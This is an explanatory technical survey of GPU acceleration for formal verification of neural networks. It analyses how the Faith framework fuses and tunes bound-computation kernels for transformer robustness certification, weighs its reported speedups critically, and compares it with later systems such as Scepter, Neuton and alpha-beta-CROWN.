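Faith saves time by changing how the GPU computes the bounds, whereas DeepT and the mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues change the mathematics of the bounds themselves. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) present *Faith* as the first framework for efficient transformer verification on GPUs. They started from the verifier of Shi and colleagues, which runs on PyTorch, a general-purpose neural network library. PyTorch's kernels suit inference, so a verifier built from them has to break every bound into a series of ordinary matrix and elementwise operations. Faith replaces them with kernels designed for bounds, which made verification 2.6 times as fast on average in Feng and colleagues' tests. The bounds are the same, so Faith proves the same properties as the original verifier and certifies the same radii.

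### Where the time goes

Inference on a sentence takes milliseconds, while verification takes seconds. Feng and colleagues timed each type of operation in the PyTorch verifier on sentences of 8 and 20 words. The dot products in attention took about 45 percent of the time, and tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1, took more than 20 percent. Together with ReLU, they took about 70 percent. Matrix multiplication, softmax and everything else took the remaining 30 percent or so. During inference, matrix multiplication takes the most time and activation functions take very little.

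Dot products take a lot of computation to verify because the verifier encloses each product between two planes. In the models that Feng and colleagues tested, embeddings have 128 entries, so the attention scores for a 20-word sentence need 20 × 20 × 128 = 51,200 products per layer. Inference does one multiplication for each. In the verifier, each plane around a product xy contains a multiple of x and a multiple of y. If one word may change, x and y each have linear bounds with 128 coefficients, so the verifier multiplies a number by a vector four times per product, which takes 512 ordinary multiplications. That makes about 26 million per layer for the scores, and the weighted sums of values need as many again. In most of these multiplications, the GPU uses a coefficient once and then writes the result back, so it probably spends more time moving data than calculating.

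Activation functions are slow for a different reason. During inference, a thread applies tanh to a number it already holds in a register. A verifier has to replace tanh with lines that depend on the range [l, u] of its input. To find l and u, it concretises the neuron's bounds by computing a norm over all their coefficients. It then multiplies the same coefficients by the slopes of the lines. If each of the two bounds has 128 coefficients, one evaluation of tanh becomes two passes over 256 numbers.

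### Reading each matrix once

The formulas in *Faith* carry linear bounds forward through a linear layer y = Wx. Let X_L and X_U be matrices that hold the coefficients of the lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs. As with intervals, a positive weight keeps the two bounds in order and a negative weight swaps them:

Y_L = W⁺X_L + W⁻X_U

Y_U = W⁺X_U + W⁻X_L.

The constants of the bounds follow the same rule. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* that interval, linear and zonotope verifiers also choose a bound by the sign of its coefficient. The mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues does the same when a backward pass substitutes the stored bounds of an attention layer.

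A straightforward PyTorch verifier creates W⁺ and W⁻ as two full-sized matrices, then runs four matrix multiplications and two additions. Every weight appears in one matrix and leaves a zero in the other, so half of the entries are zeros. Sparse-matrix libraries store and multiply only the nonzero entries, but they help only when those entries are rare. In the slides for their conference talk, Feng and colleagues judge matrices that are half zeros too dense for cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's sparse-matrix library. The PyTorch verifier therefore uses ordinary multiplication, which reads the zeros and multiplies by them.

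Faith stores W as one matrix instead of storing its positive and negative parts separately. If W has M rows and N columns, the kernel therefore reads MN numbers from global memory rather than 2MN. A block of threads copies part of W into shared memory unchanged. Each thread then splits a weight into its positive and negative parts as it loads the weight into its own registers. For example, 3 becomes 3 and 0, and −2 becomes 0 and −2. A thread can compute the two parts of a weight w as max(w, 0) and min(w, 0), which needs no branch.

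The other saving comes from computing Y_L and Y_U together. Each needs both X_L and X_U, so four separate multiplications read each of these N × K matrices twice, for a total of 4NK numbers. Faith's kernel loads each piece of X_L and X_U into shared memory once and uses it for both results, which halves the reads to 2NK. Each thread adds up its entries of Y_L and Y_U in registers and writes only the finished sums to global memory.

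Feng and colleagues give the counts in symbols, and it helps to put numbers in. Take a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs per position and a 25-word sentence in which one word may change. Then M = N = 128, and K is 25 × 128 = 3,200, because every position has its own block of 128 coefficient columns. If every multiplication and addition is a separate kernel, the traffic to and from global memory is roughly:

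| Numbers moved | Separate kernels | Faith's fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Input bounds read | 1,638,400 | 819,200 |
| Partial products written and read back | 3,276,800 | 0 |
| Output bounds written | 819,200 | 819,200 |
| Total | 5,767,168 | 1,654,784 |

The fused kernel moves about 3.5 times less data than the unfused version, and little of the difference comes from the weights. The first row assumes, as Feng and colleagues do, that each half of W is read once. Four separate multiplications would read each half twice, but even then the weights would make up only about one percent of the total. Over half the traffic in the unfused version is partial products that one kernel writes and the next reads back. These figures are idealised because a real matrix multiplication works through its inputs piece by piece and reads some pieces several times. PyTorch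 can also add a product directly to an existing matrix, which would avoid some of the traffic in the third row.

### Which operations can share a kernel

Ordinary deep-learning software already fuses kernels across operations. *TVM* (2018) gives the fusion rules for the TVM compiler, which generates GPU code for neural networks. The compiler can fuse an operation such as a convolution with an elementwise operation that follows it, and a sum with elementwise operations that come before it, such as a scaling of the terms. It can also fuse elementwise operations with each other, but it cannot fuse a few operations, such as sorting, with anything.

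These rules don't work for computing bounds, mainly because activation functions are no longer elementwise. In inference, ReLU needs only one number, which the preceding matrix multiplication has left in a register. The thread compares it with zero before writing it out, so the ReLU adds no memory traffic. In verification, how a neuron is treated depends on its bounds l and u, and computing these requires the neuron's entire row of coefficients.

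A matrix multiplication kernel divides its output into tiles and gives each tile to a different block of threads. If the tiles are 64 columns wide, a row of 128 coefficients spans two tiles, so neither block has the whole row. Blocks normally can't read each other's shared memory, so they have to combine their results through global memory, and none can safely read the others' results until all have finished. NVIDIA's *Faster Parallel Reductions on Kepler*, a tutorial on summing numbers on a GPU, handles this by starting a second kernel. For the same reason, a verifier finishes the multiplication in one kernel and starts the ReLU in another.

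Feng and colleagues replace the usual rules with ones based on three types of operator:

- **Dense** operators are matrix multiplications.
- **Strictly elementwise** operators, such as additions and multiplications of matching entries, need no information from the rest of the row.
- **Input-reduction-compute** operators begin with a reduction, which combines many numbers into one, and use the result in further computation. ReLU and tanh belong here because they begin with concretisation, and so does softmax because it begins with a sum.

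Faith then applies these rules to consecutive operators:

| Earlier operator | Later operator | Can they share a kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Strictly elementwise | Yes |
| Dense | Input-reduction-compute | No |
| Input-reduction-compute | Strictly elementwise | Yes |
| Strictly elementwise | Strictly elementwise | Yes |

A feed-forward block consists of a matrix multiplication, a ReLU, another matrix multiplication and a residual addition. Inference can run it as two kernels, each combining a multiplication with the operation after it. Faith's rules give three kernels, because the ReLU needs its own while the residual addition can still be combined with the second multiplication.

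The ban on fusing a matrix multiplication with a ReLU is practical, not mathematically necessary. If a tile were wide enough to hold complete rows, its block could concretise them before writing anything to global memory. This is plausible for rows of 128 coefficients, but each additional word that may change adds another 128 to every row, and tiles would soon become too large for shared memory. Banning the fusion altogether is simpler and works for any number of words.

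Chains of reductions also remain unfused, because the rules above include no way to merge one reduction with the next. The softmax bounds contain such a chain, since the verifier concretises the scores and later the sum of their exponentials. *RedFuser* (2026) presents a system, built on TVM, that fuses such chains in ordinary models. It finds the chains, rewrites each reduction as a mathematical expression, and derives a single kernel from the expressions where it can. A similar approach might shorten the softmax step in verification, although bounds on a softmax involve far more numbers per entry than the softmax itself.

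### Adding up coefficients with a warp

Verification involves many activation functions, and a single function can have several valid relaxations, so writing a separate kernel for each would take a lot of work. Feng and colleagues noticed that most of them reduce to a few computing patterns. One is matrix multiplication, which existing libraries already handle well. Faith has a separate kernel design for each of three others: adding up the entries of a vector, multiplying entries by a factor that depends on a neuron's range, and multiplying a whole vector by one number.

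Concretisation is the main source of long sums because it computes a norm of the coefficients. Feng and colleagues write the sum inside the norm in a general form, as the sum of f(x) over the entries x of a vector. For a Euclidean ball, for example, f squares each entry.

One thread could add 32 numbers in 32 steps while the other threads sit idle. Splitting the numbers among many threads is faster, but the threads then have to combine their partial sums, which is slow through global memory. Faith uses a GPU instruction that lets a thread read a register of another thread in the same warp. NVIDIA's *Using CUDA Warp-Level Primitives* explains the procedure. Each of the 32 threads starts with one number. In the first exchange, thread 1 adds the number held by thread 17, thread 2 adds that of thread 18, and so on, so 16 threads each hold the sum of two numbers. The next four exchanges are between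 threads 8, 4, 2 and then 1 apart. After these five exchanges, thread 1 has the sum of all 32 numbers. Reading registers directly is faster than using shared memory, which needs a store, a load and an extra register for the address.

The models in *Faith* have embeddings with 128 entries, so a neuron has 128 coefficients in each bound when one word may change. A simple way to add up 128 numbers is to divide them into four chunks of 32, apply the five exchanges to each chunk, and add each chunk's result to a running total. Each chunk takes six steps, five for the exchanges and one for the addition, so all four take 24.

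Faith postpones the exchanges until the end. Thread 1 adds up numbers 1, 33, 65 and 97, thread 2 adds up numbers 2, 34, 66 and 98, and so on. This takes four accumulation steps, all within the threads' own registers, and leaves the warp with 32 partial sums, which five exchanges combine into one. The total is nine steps, compared with 24 for the simple scheme and 128 for a single thread. In general, 32k numbers take k + 5 steps with Faith's method and 6k with the simple one. For 1,024 numbers, which would correspond to eight words that may change, the counts are 37 and 192. As vectors grow longer, the simple scheme's step count approaches six times Faith's.

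Faith also has neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers, so that less of the data fetched from memory is wasted. According to NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, a GPU fetches global memory in pieces of 32 bytes and merges the requests of a warp where it can. When the 32 threads of a warp read 32 consecutive four-byte numbers, they use every byte of four pieces. If the numbers lie 32 bytes or more apart, the GPU has to fetch 32 pieces, and seven-eighths of the data is wasted. If each thread instead added up its own run of consecutive numbers, the threads would read from places far apart and cause much of this waste.

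Faith uses known GPU programming techniques. Well before Faith, NVIDIA recommended adding up numbers in registers before exchanging anything between threads, so the 24-step scheme is a fairly weak baseline. Faith's contribution is to recognise that concretisation is a reduction that should be computed this way, and to combine it with the operations around it.

### Loading once for concretisation and rescaling

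Once the verifier has l and u, it handles each activation function by multiplying the coefficients of the neuron's upper and lower bounds by the slopes of two lines that enclose the function between l and u. For a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line has slope 3/4, so every coefficient of the upper bound is multiplied by 0.75. The lower line has slope 1 under CROWN's rule, so the lower bound's coefficients stay the same. If l is at least zero, both slopes are 1, and if u is at most zero, both are 0. Tanh and SiLU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU, have their own formulas for the slopes. Since the slopes depend only on l and u, the same kernel design works for each function with a different formula inserted.

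Written as separate kernels, concretisation and rescaling both read the neuron's coefficients from global memory. Faith combines them in one kernel with three steps:

1. A group of threads, by default a warp of 32, copies the coefficients of the neuron's lower and upper bounds from global memory to shared memory.
2. The threads compute l and u together with the reduction described above and put the two results in shared memory.
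3. Each thread takes coefficients from shared memory, multiplies them by the factor that l and u determine, and writes the results to global memory.

For the neuron with 128 coefficients in each bound, this means reading 256 numbers from global memory instead of the 512 that separate kernels would read. The saving over the PyTorch version is probably larger. A PyTorch program usually handles the three ReLU cases by computing masks or alternative results for all neurons and then combining them, and each step makes another pass over global memory.

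Assigning a whole warp to one neuron also prevents divergence. In Faith's kernel, all 32 threads in a warp work on coefficients of the same neuron and share the same l and u, so they always take the same branch. Different warps can take different branches without a slowdown. If each thread handled a different neuron, one warp might have some neurons that are always active, some that are always inactive, and some whose range crosses zero, and it would have to run the code for all three cases.

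Faith may also save time in a way that Feng and colleagues do not count. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers often lose time between kernels, while the CPU determines what the GPU should do next. If that decision depends on a number the GPU has just computed, the GPU has to wait for the CPU, even when transferring the number takes almost no time. Faith chooses the line inside the kernel, right after computing l and u, so the CPU does not have to make a decision between the two steps.

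### One number times a whole vector

The remaining pattern occurs in attention, the largest item in the profile. To express the lower plane around a product xy in terms of the embeddings, the verifier multiplies the coefficient vector of x by the scalar l_y and the coefficient vector of y by the scalar l_x.

Faith assigns each of these multiplications to a warp of 32 threads, so each thread processes four of the 128 coefficients. A single thread would have to process all 128 alone, which would make poor use of the GPU. The warp reads the number l_y from global memory once and passes it to all its threads, whereas in a simple implementation each thread would read it separately. For longer vectors, Faith can use several warps, one of which reads l_y and puts it in shared memory for the others. With four warps, each thread would handle one of the 128 coefficients.

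It is unclear how much the broadcast itself saves. NVIDIA explains that a GPU merges the memory requests of a warp, so 32 threads that read the same number at the same time should cause only one memory transaction even without the broadcast. Sharing the number within a warp may therefore save little, and sharing it between warps may matter more. Dividing the vector among many threads is probably at least as important as the broadcast. The dot-product kernels also benefit from loading the lower and upper bounds together, as in the linear layers, because both planes use the same coefficient vectors.

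### Choosing among possible kernels

In all these designs, a programmer has to decide how large a tile to load into shared memory, how many threads to put in a block, and how many warps to assign to one vector. The best choice depends on the GPU, the length of the sentence and the size of the embeddings. Large tiles may leave part of the GPU idle when the sentence is short, while small tiles make the kernel read the same data more often.

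Compilers such as TVM and its successor Ansor also search for good settings automatically. They time a sample of candidate kernels and train a cost model, a small machine-learning model that predicts how fast the other candidates will run. Feng and colleagues object that this model has to learn the limits of the hardware from timings alone, and some of those limits have abrupt effects. For example, keeping more data in registers usually makes a matrix multiplication faster. But if a kernel needs more registers than a thread can have, the compiler moves the excess to what NVIDIA calls local memory, which is part of global memory and just as slow. A setting that keeps slightly more data in registers than the best one can therefore be much slower.

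Faith gives the tuner this information directly, in a file written once for each type of GPU. Hard rules list absolute limits, such as the amount of shared memory and the number of registers per thread. Soft rules describe properties that involve a trade-off, such as the number of multiprocessors (the units of the GPU that run blocks of threads) and the number of threads each can run. More threads per block usually speed up that block's part of the work, but they can prevent other blocks from running on the same multiprocessor. For example, a multiprocessor with room for 2,048 threads can fit only two blocks of 768 threads, which leaves a quarter of the room empty, while four blocks of 512 would fill it.

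The search has two phases. In the first, Faith estimates how many registers and how much shared memory each candidate needs and discards those that break a hard rule, without timing any of them. In the second, it measures a small random sample of the remaining candidates on the GPU and uses the results to train a cost model with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The model predicts each candidate's running time from its settings, such as tile size, and the properties of the hardware. Faith then measures the most promising candidates on the GPU and uses the results to improve the model for the next round. After five rounds by default, it keeps the fastest kernel it has measured. Because this choice is based on measured times, a wrong prediction can make Faith miss a good kernel but not misjudge the speed of the one it keeps.

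Faith tunes its kernels automatically, but the kernels appear to be partly handwritten. Feng and colleagues criticise TVM and Ansor for relying on handwritten templates in which only values such as the tile size can change. Boyuan Feng's code repository, *Faith-NNVerificationCompiler*, describes the project as the first compiler for neural network verification, but it also contains a directory of hand-tuned kernels. Faith seems to differ from the older compilers mostly in having templates made for bounds. To verify a new activation function, a user still has to work out lines that bound it above and below, and can then apply them using the existing kernel design.

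### The same bounds, apart from rounding

Faith uses the same planes to bound products and the same lines to bound activation functions as the verifier it speeds up. Feng and colleagues stress that Faith generates the same bounds as the PyTorch, TVM and Ansor versions they compared it with. If the original verifier returns "unknown" for a sentence at some radius, so does Faith. Users can use the time saved to verify more sentences or run more steps of the binary search for the certified radius, but the gap between that radius and the true one stays the same.

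This kind of equivalence has been proved for later systems. For example, Singh and colleagues built Scepter, which generates verification code specialised to one network architecture, and proved that the generated code computes the same bounds as the general verifier in exact arithmetic. But GPUs round every result, so adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, as NVIDIA notes. Faith's nine-step reduction adds the 128 coefficients in a different order from a single thread adding them one by one, so its bounds may differ slightly from the PyTorch version's. Such a small difference can change a verdict only if the bound on the margin is extremely close to zero.

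## How much faster does Faith make verification?

Feng and colleagues report that Faith is 2.6 times as fast as the PyTorch verifier on average, with individual speedups between 2.1 and 3.4. They also compared Faith with versions of the same verifier that the compilers TVM and Ansor generated.

The tests used transformers with one to six layers, four attention heads and embeddings of 128 entries, on sentences from SST and Yelp. SST sentences average 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Yelp sentences 98. The tests ran on an NVIDIA A100 and an older V100. TVM and Ansor take minutes to compile a single operator. Feng and colleagues left this time out of their measurements, which favours the two compilers, but they don't report Faith's own tuning time either.

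They report times in seconds only for SST on the A100. The last column below is the ratio of the other two:

| Layers | PyTorch | Faith | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 s | 4.0 s | 2.3 |
| 2 | 18 s | 7.2 s | 2.5 |
| 3 | 25 s | 7.8 s | 3.2 |
| 4 | 28 s | 10.9 s | 2.6 |
| 5 | 31 s | 12.6 s | 2.5 |
| 6 | 37 s | 15.4 s | 2.4 |

On Yelp, the A100 speedup was only 2.1x to 2.3x, so Faith seems to help slightly less with longer sentences. The top speedup of 3.4x must come from the V100, because no average on the A100 exceeds 3.2x. For the six-layer model, verifying all 1,821 SST test sentences would take about 8 hours with Faith and 19 hours with PyTorch.

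Deeper models need more work per layer, but the second layer adds 9 seconds to the PyTorch time and the fourth adds only 3. Feng and colleagues define verification as finding the largest radius, which takes a search with many bound computations, and they do not say how many each run included. If the number varied, that could explain the uneven growth. It would not affect the speedups as long as both programs took the same search steps.

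### Why the compilers lost to PyTorch

On SST with the A100, Faith was 17.2 times as fast as TVM and 15.9 times as fast as Ansor, but only about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The verifier must therefore have run six to seven times slower with either compiler than with plain PyTorch. On Yelp, the same calculation gives 12 to 13 times slower.

Feng and colleagues attribute the compilers' poor results to their templates, which split each bound computation into several standard kernels. PyTorch also splits it, so the templates may explain why the compilers gained little, but they don't explain why the compilers were slower than PyTorch. The single-operator tests are slightly more informative. On the matrix products, TVM ran at 0.33 times PyTorch's speed and Ansor at 0.73 times. PyTorch uses hand-tuned kernels for these products, and generated code often fails to match their speed. On ReLU, however,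 both compilers were about ten times as fast as PyTorch.

Slow matrix products alone cannot explain TVM's total slowdown. Everything other than dot products, tanh and ReLU took only about 30 percent of the PyTorch verifier's time, so even if TVM ran all of it three times slower, the running time would grow by only about 60 percent. To reach the measured slowdown, dot products and tanh would have to run about nine times slower than in PyTorch. Feng and colleagues say they give no results for TVM and Ansor on these two operators because neither compiler supports the computing patterns. They do not explain how the two compilers could still verify whole transformers, so the end-to-end comparison with them deserves little weight.

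### The operator speedups do not add up to the total

Measured one at a time on the A100, the operators gained far more than the verifier as a whole:

| Operator | Average speedup over PyTorch | Share of PyTorch's time |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 26.5 | about 45% |
| Tanh | 138 | a little over 20% |
| ReLU | 141 | about 5% |
| Matrix product | 5.1 | part of the remaining 30% |

The speedup for matrix products is plausible. For sentences of 64 and 128 words, which fully occupy the GPU, it falls to 3.85 times, close to the reduction in data movement of about 3.5 times estimated from the memory counts in the previous section. The speedups for ReLU and tanh are much larger than reading the coefficients once instead of twice could produce. Part of these gains probably comes from an inefficient baseline, since TVM and Ansor made the ReLU step ten times faster without any optimizations specific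 to bounds.

The shares and speedups together predict a total. Each operator's new time is its old share divided by its speedup. Let s be the speedup of the remaining 30 percent. As a fraction of the PyTorch time, Faith should then need

0.45/26.5 + 0.20/138 + 0.05/141 + 0.30/s ≈ 0.019 + 0.30/s.

If everything in the last term sped up as much as the matrix products (s = 5.1), the result would be 0.078, making Faith about 13 times as fast as PyTorch. If none of it sped up (s = 1), the result would be 0.319, making Faith 3.1 times as fast. The measured average speedup is 2.5, lower than both predictions. Faith took 4 seconds on the one-layer model, compared with a predicted 0.7 to 2.9, and 15.4 seconds on the six-layer model, compared with a predicted 2.9 to 11.8.

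The time shares come from fairly short sentences and may well differ for longer ones, but inaccurate shares cannot be the whole explanation. If every part of a program becomes at least 3.85 times as fast, so does the whole program, whatever the shares. Some substantial part of the verifier must therefore have sped up much less than the four operators in the table. If that part did not speed up at all, it took between a quarter and two fifths of the original running time.

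Softmax is one candidate, because Feng and colleagues report no separate speedup for it. Another is time spent outside the kernels, such as memory allocation or the CPU delays described in the previous section. A rough calculation makes the second candidate more plausible. For the layer with 128 inputs and outputs in the previous section, the separate kernels move about 5.8 million numbers, or 23 megabytes. An A100 can move about 1.5 terabytes per second, so this takes about 15 microseconds. A one-layer transformer contains only a few such layers, plus the attention products. A running time of 9.1 seconds therefore suggests that each run computed the bounds very many times, that the GPU was idle for much of the time, or both.

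The operator tests may also have used more favourable conditions than the full verifier. Their averages cover lengths from 2 to 128 words, and Faith's advantage on matrix products was larger for short sentences. Feng and colleagues do not provide a profile of Faith showing where the remaining 4 to 15 seconds go, which would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, users can realistically expect a speedup of 2 to 3 times, and the three-digit operator speedups are of little use in predicting it.

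### What the evaluation leaves out

Feng and colleagues do not report memory use. Fusing kernels removes some temporary matrices, so Faith probably needs less memory than the PyTorch version, but the results don't show whether it could verify a sentence or model that previously did not fit in memory. They tested embedding sizes of up to 640 only on matrix products, where the average speedup was 4.2 times. The complete models they tested had embedding sizes of at most 128 and no more than six layers.

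Feng and colleagues cite DeepT but did not compare Faith with it or with any other method of computing bounds. They also did not switch off Faith's optimisations one by one in the full verifier. For example, they credit automatic tuning for the similar results on the two GPUs, but they did not measure Faith's speed with fixed settings.

### Little sign of uptake

Boyuan Feng's published code looks like a research prototype that nobody has developed into a tool. Its instructions require PyTorch 1.8.0 and CUDA 10.2, a version of NVIDIA's GPU programming platform that predates support for the A100. Users have to replace a file path from the author's machine, the section on code structure is empty, and there are no releases.

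Few later researchers have used or discussed Faith. Liu and colleagues built their 2026 transformer verifier from CrownBaF, the original code of Shi and colleagues, and ran 1,400 verification tasks with it on two NVIDIA A6000 GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin discuss earlier work on GPU verification without mentioning Faith.

One likely reason is that newer verifiers tune their relaxations by gradient descent, as one of Liu and colleagues' two methods does. This requires the derivative of the final bound with respect to every tunable number. PyTorch computes these derivatives automatically for its own operations, but a custom kernel normally needs a second, hand-written kernel to compute them. Researchers trying a new relaxation may reasonably prefer slow code that is easy to change.

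General frameworks also remain common for verifying other networks. For example, Bright, which entered the yearly neural network verifier competition *VNN-COMP* in 2026, runs on JAX, a numerical library with its own compiler. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Bright's developers wanted a research tool that is easy to customise.

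### Can ordinary compilers do the job now?

PyTorch has included a compiler, torch.compile, since version 2.0. According to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), it records a program as a graph of operations, then fuses operations and generates code for them. This seems similar to what Faith does by hand, but two obstacles remain.

Current compilers cannot perform some fusions that involve several matrix products. *RESOLVE* (2026) gives an example from ordinary inference, a feed-forward block that multiplies the same input by two weight matrices and combines the results. Neither PyTorch's compiler nor NVIDIA's TensorRT merges this into one kernel. Faith's kernel for linear layers has a similar form, with two halves of a weight matrix and two sets of bounds, so a compiler would probably not perform that fusion either. Programmers can write such kernels themselves in Triton, a language for GPU code, and *RESOLVE*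 describes doing so with help from an AI agent. Rewriting Faith's kernels today would probably take much less work than writing them did in 2022.

The other obstacle is the verifier's own control code. Singh and colleagues applied torch.compile to general-purpose verifiers on ten networks, and every one became at least 2.2 times slower. The verifiers' Python code constantly chooses which parts of the coefficient matrix to multiply and how to store the result. The compiler could not include these choices in its graph, so it split the graph at 436 to 1,159 points per network. TVM and Ansor may have had a similar problem in 2022, though Feng and colleagues do not mention one.

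### Compilers designed for bounds

Two newer systems address the control code directly. Neuton, by Singh and colleagues, generates PyTorch-style code for whole layers from a description of how to bound a single neuron. A complete method takes 11 to 67 lines. The generated code stores only the blocks of the coefficient matrix that can be nonzero, and it replaces common sequences of operations with faster ones. Without these two optimisations, the code would be 30 times slower on average.

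In CPU tests, Neuton matched or beat auto_LiRPA, a widely used PyTorch library for computing bounds, on two simpler methods. On DeepPoly, a linear-bound method closely related to CROWN, it ran at 0.73 times the library's speed. Neuton's generality slows it down here because its code has to work out the pattern of nonzero blocks again in every run.

Scepter removes that repeated work. Singh and colleagues noticed that the pattern usually depends on the network's architecture and not on its weights or the perturbation set. For example, if a network has two convolutions that each combine three neighbouring values, with a ReLU between them, each output depends on five neighbouring inputs, whatever the weights are. Scepter works out all such patterns once and generates a program that contains only the numerical steps.

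The backward pass needed a small change to make this possible. A general verifier chooses where to substitute next by checking which coefficients are nonzero, so it needs their values. Scepter follows the network's connections instead, so it sometimes substitutes a term whose coefficient is zero. This wastes a little work but doesn't change the bound.

Singh and colleagues measured this specialisation separately from ordinary compilation:

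| Method | Speedup from specialisation | Further speedup from torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 10.1 | 1.15 |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals, then linear bounds) | 25.1 | 1.45 |
| DeepPoly | 10.6 | 1.80 |

Most of the gain comes from removing decisions, and torch.compile helps only after they are removed. On an A100, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on average and cut GPU idle time by a factor of 14. auto_LiRPA typically copied data from the GPU to the CPU 281 times per batch of inputs, while Scepter never did. These figures come from different networks than Faith's, but they make idle time a more credible explanation for Faith's modest overall speedup.

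Faith's speedup shrinks as networks grow. Compared with auto_LiRPA on DeepPoly, the speedup was 8.5x for networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons and just under 2x for those with 100,000 to a million. Larger matrices take a GPU longer to process, so delays between kernels make up a smaller share of the running time.

Computing bounds faster can also lead to more proofs, even when each bound is no tighter. Singh and colleagues tried to prove 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone by splitting the inputs into smaller regions and computing bounds for each one. With 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved all 80, while the same procedure with auto_LiRPA proved 12. The two programs compute the same kind of bound, but Scepter processed about five times as many regions per second.

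Singh and colleagues tested both systems on fully connected and convolutional networks, and Scepter also on residual networks. They did not test either system on transformers. Handling attention would require rules for softmax and for products of two uncertain numbers. Scepter also generates its program for a fixed input size, so a transformer verifier built this way would need either a separate program for each sentence length or padding for short sentences, which would add computation time.

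## How do general GPU verifiers handle transformers?

Neither Neuton nor Scepter has verified a transformer, but auto_LiRPA, the library they use as a baseline, supports transformers. Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced the library in 2020, and it computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won VNN-COMP every year since 2023. Unlike Faith and DeepT, which have special code for attention, auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN break attention down into the same small operations as any other network. When the bounds are inconclusive, they also split the problem into smaller ones and try again, which Faith and DeepT don't do.

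### One rule for each operation

auto_LiRPA represents a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, an addition or an exponential, and its connections lead to the operations that use its result. Every type of operation has its own bounding rule, which turns coefficients on the node's output into coefficients on its inputs. For linear layers, ReLUs and products, these are the rules described in earlier sections. The backward pass applies them from the output to the input, so users can verify a new architecture without deriving any mathematics, as long as the library has a rule for each operation in it.

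When a value feeds several operations, the backward pass must add the coefficients from all of them before it continues past that value. Take the residual block y = x + ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]. To find a lower bound, the pass starts with the coefficient 1 on y. The addition sends 1 directly to x and 1 to the ReLU, which sends x the slope a of its lower line, so the total coefficient of x is 1 + a. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a simple way to handle this. For each node, the pass keeps a count of the later operations that still have to send it coefficients, and it processes the node when the count reaches zero. In a transformer layer, the vector that enters attention feeds the queries, keys, values and residual connection, so it collects coefficients from four paths.

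This backward pass goes straight through attention. The 2020 transformer verifier of Shi, Zhang and colleagues avoided propagating backward through attention because the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sentence length. General verifiers mostly run on small vision transformers, which cut an image into a few patches and treat each patch like a word, so this growth is probably less of a problem for them.

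### Tuning the slopes

In the residual block above, the lower bound is −(1 + a), and a can be any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN's rule picks a = 1 because the range of x is symmetric, which gives −2. The true minimum is −1, which the bound reaches at a = 0. α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient descent:

1. Run CROWN once and take its slopes as the starting values.
2. Compute the bound and its derivative with respect to every slope.
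3. Move each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and return it to the range from 0 to 1 if it has left it.
4. Repeat.

Here the derivative of the bound with respect to a is −1 everywhere, so each step lowers a until it reaches 0. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any step without risking a false proof. LeCates and Wu used 20 steps in their tests, and each step repeated the full CROWN analysis.

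A neuron needs more than one slope because the best slope for a lower bound on the output is usually not the best for an upper bound. The passes that compute the ranges of earlier neurons also have their own slopes, which take up a lot of memory.

Tuning can also make the bounds worse overall. It may loosen the range of a neuron in the middle of the network because that tightens the output bound for the moment, and more ReLUs may then have ranges that cross zero. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, therefore keeps the tightest range it has found so far for each neuron.

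*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended slope tuning to the products in attention. Two pairs of planes enclose a product equally well, and any weighted average of the two upper planes is also a valid upper plane, so the weight α can be tuned like a slope. In the earlier example with q = x and k = 1 − x, the two upper planes became 3x + 1 and 1 − x, with maxima of 4 and 2 for x in [−1, 1]. With weight α on the first, their average is 1 + (4α − 1)x. At α = 1/4 the terms in x cancel, and the upper bound is 1. This is half the better original bound, though still above the true maximum of 0.25.

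### Splitting what the bounds leave open

Adjusting the slopes doesn't remove every error. The first section's example was z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The true maximum of z is 2, but the linear upper bound stays at 3 because it uses only the upper lines of the two ReLUs, whose slopes are fixed.

Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the range of y₁ at zero. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so it needs no relaxation there:

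- If y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and z ≤ y₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2.
- If y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs y₁, and z ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. Splitting y₂ as well gives z = y₁ when y₂ ≤ 0 and z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ when y₂ ≥ 0. Both are at most 2.

Every input belongs to at least one of the three final subproblems, so z ≤ 2 holds for all inputs. In general, the verifier keeps a pool of undecided subproblems. It repeatedly takes some out, splits each at one neuron, and bounds the two halves. It discards the halves it can prove and returns the rest to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty.

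A split also restricts which inputs are possible, but concretisation over the whole input box ignores this. Suppose the backward pass for the half with y₁ ≤ 0 ends with the upper bound x₁ + x₂/2. Its maximum over the whole box is 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but that point is outside this half because y₁ is 2 there. The verifier can subtract β·y₁ from the bound for any β ≥ 0, because y₁ is never positive in this half and so the subtraction never lowers the bound there. With β = 1/2, the bound becomes x₁/2, and its maximum over the box falls to 0.5, which is exact. The β values are Lagrange multipliers, also called dual variables, and give α,β-CROWN the β in its name. The verifier tunes them by gradient descent along with the slopes.

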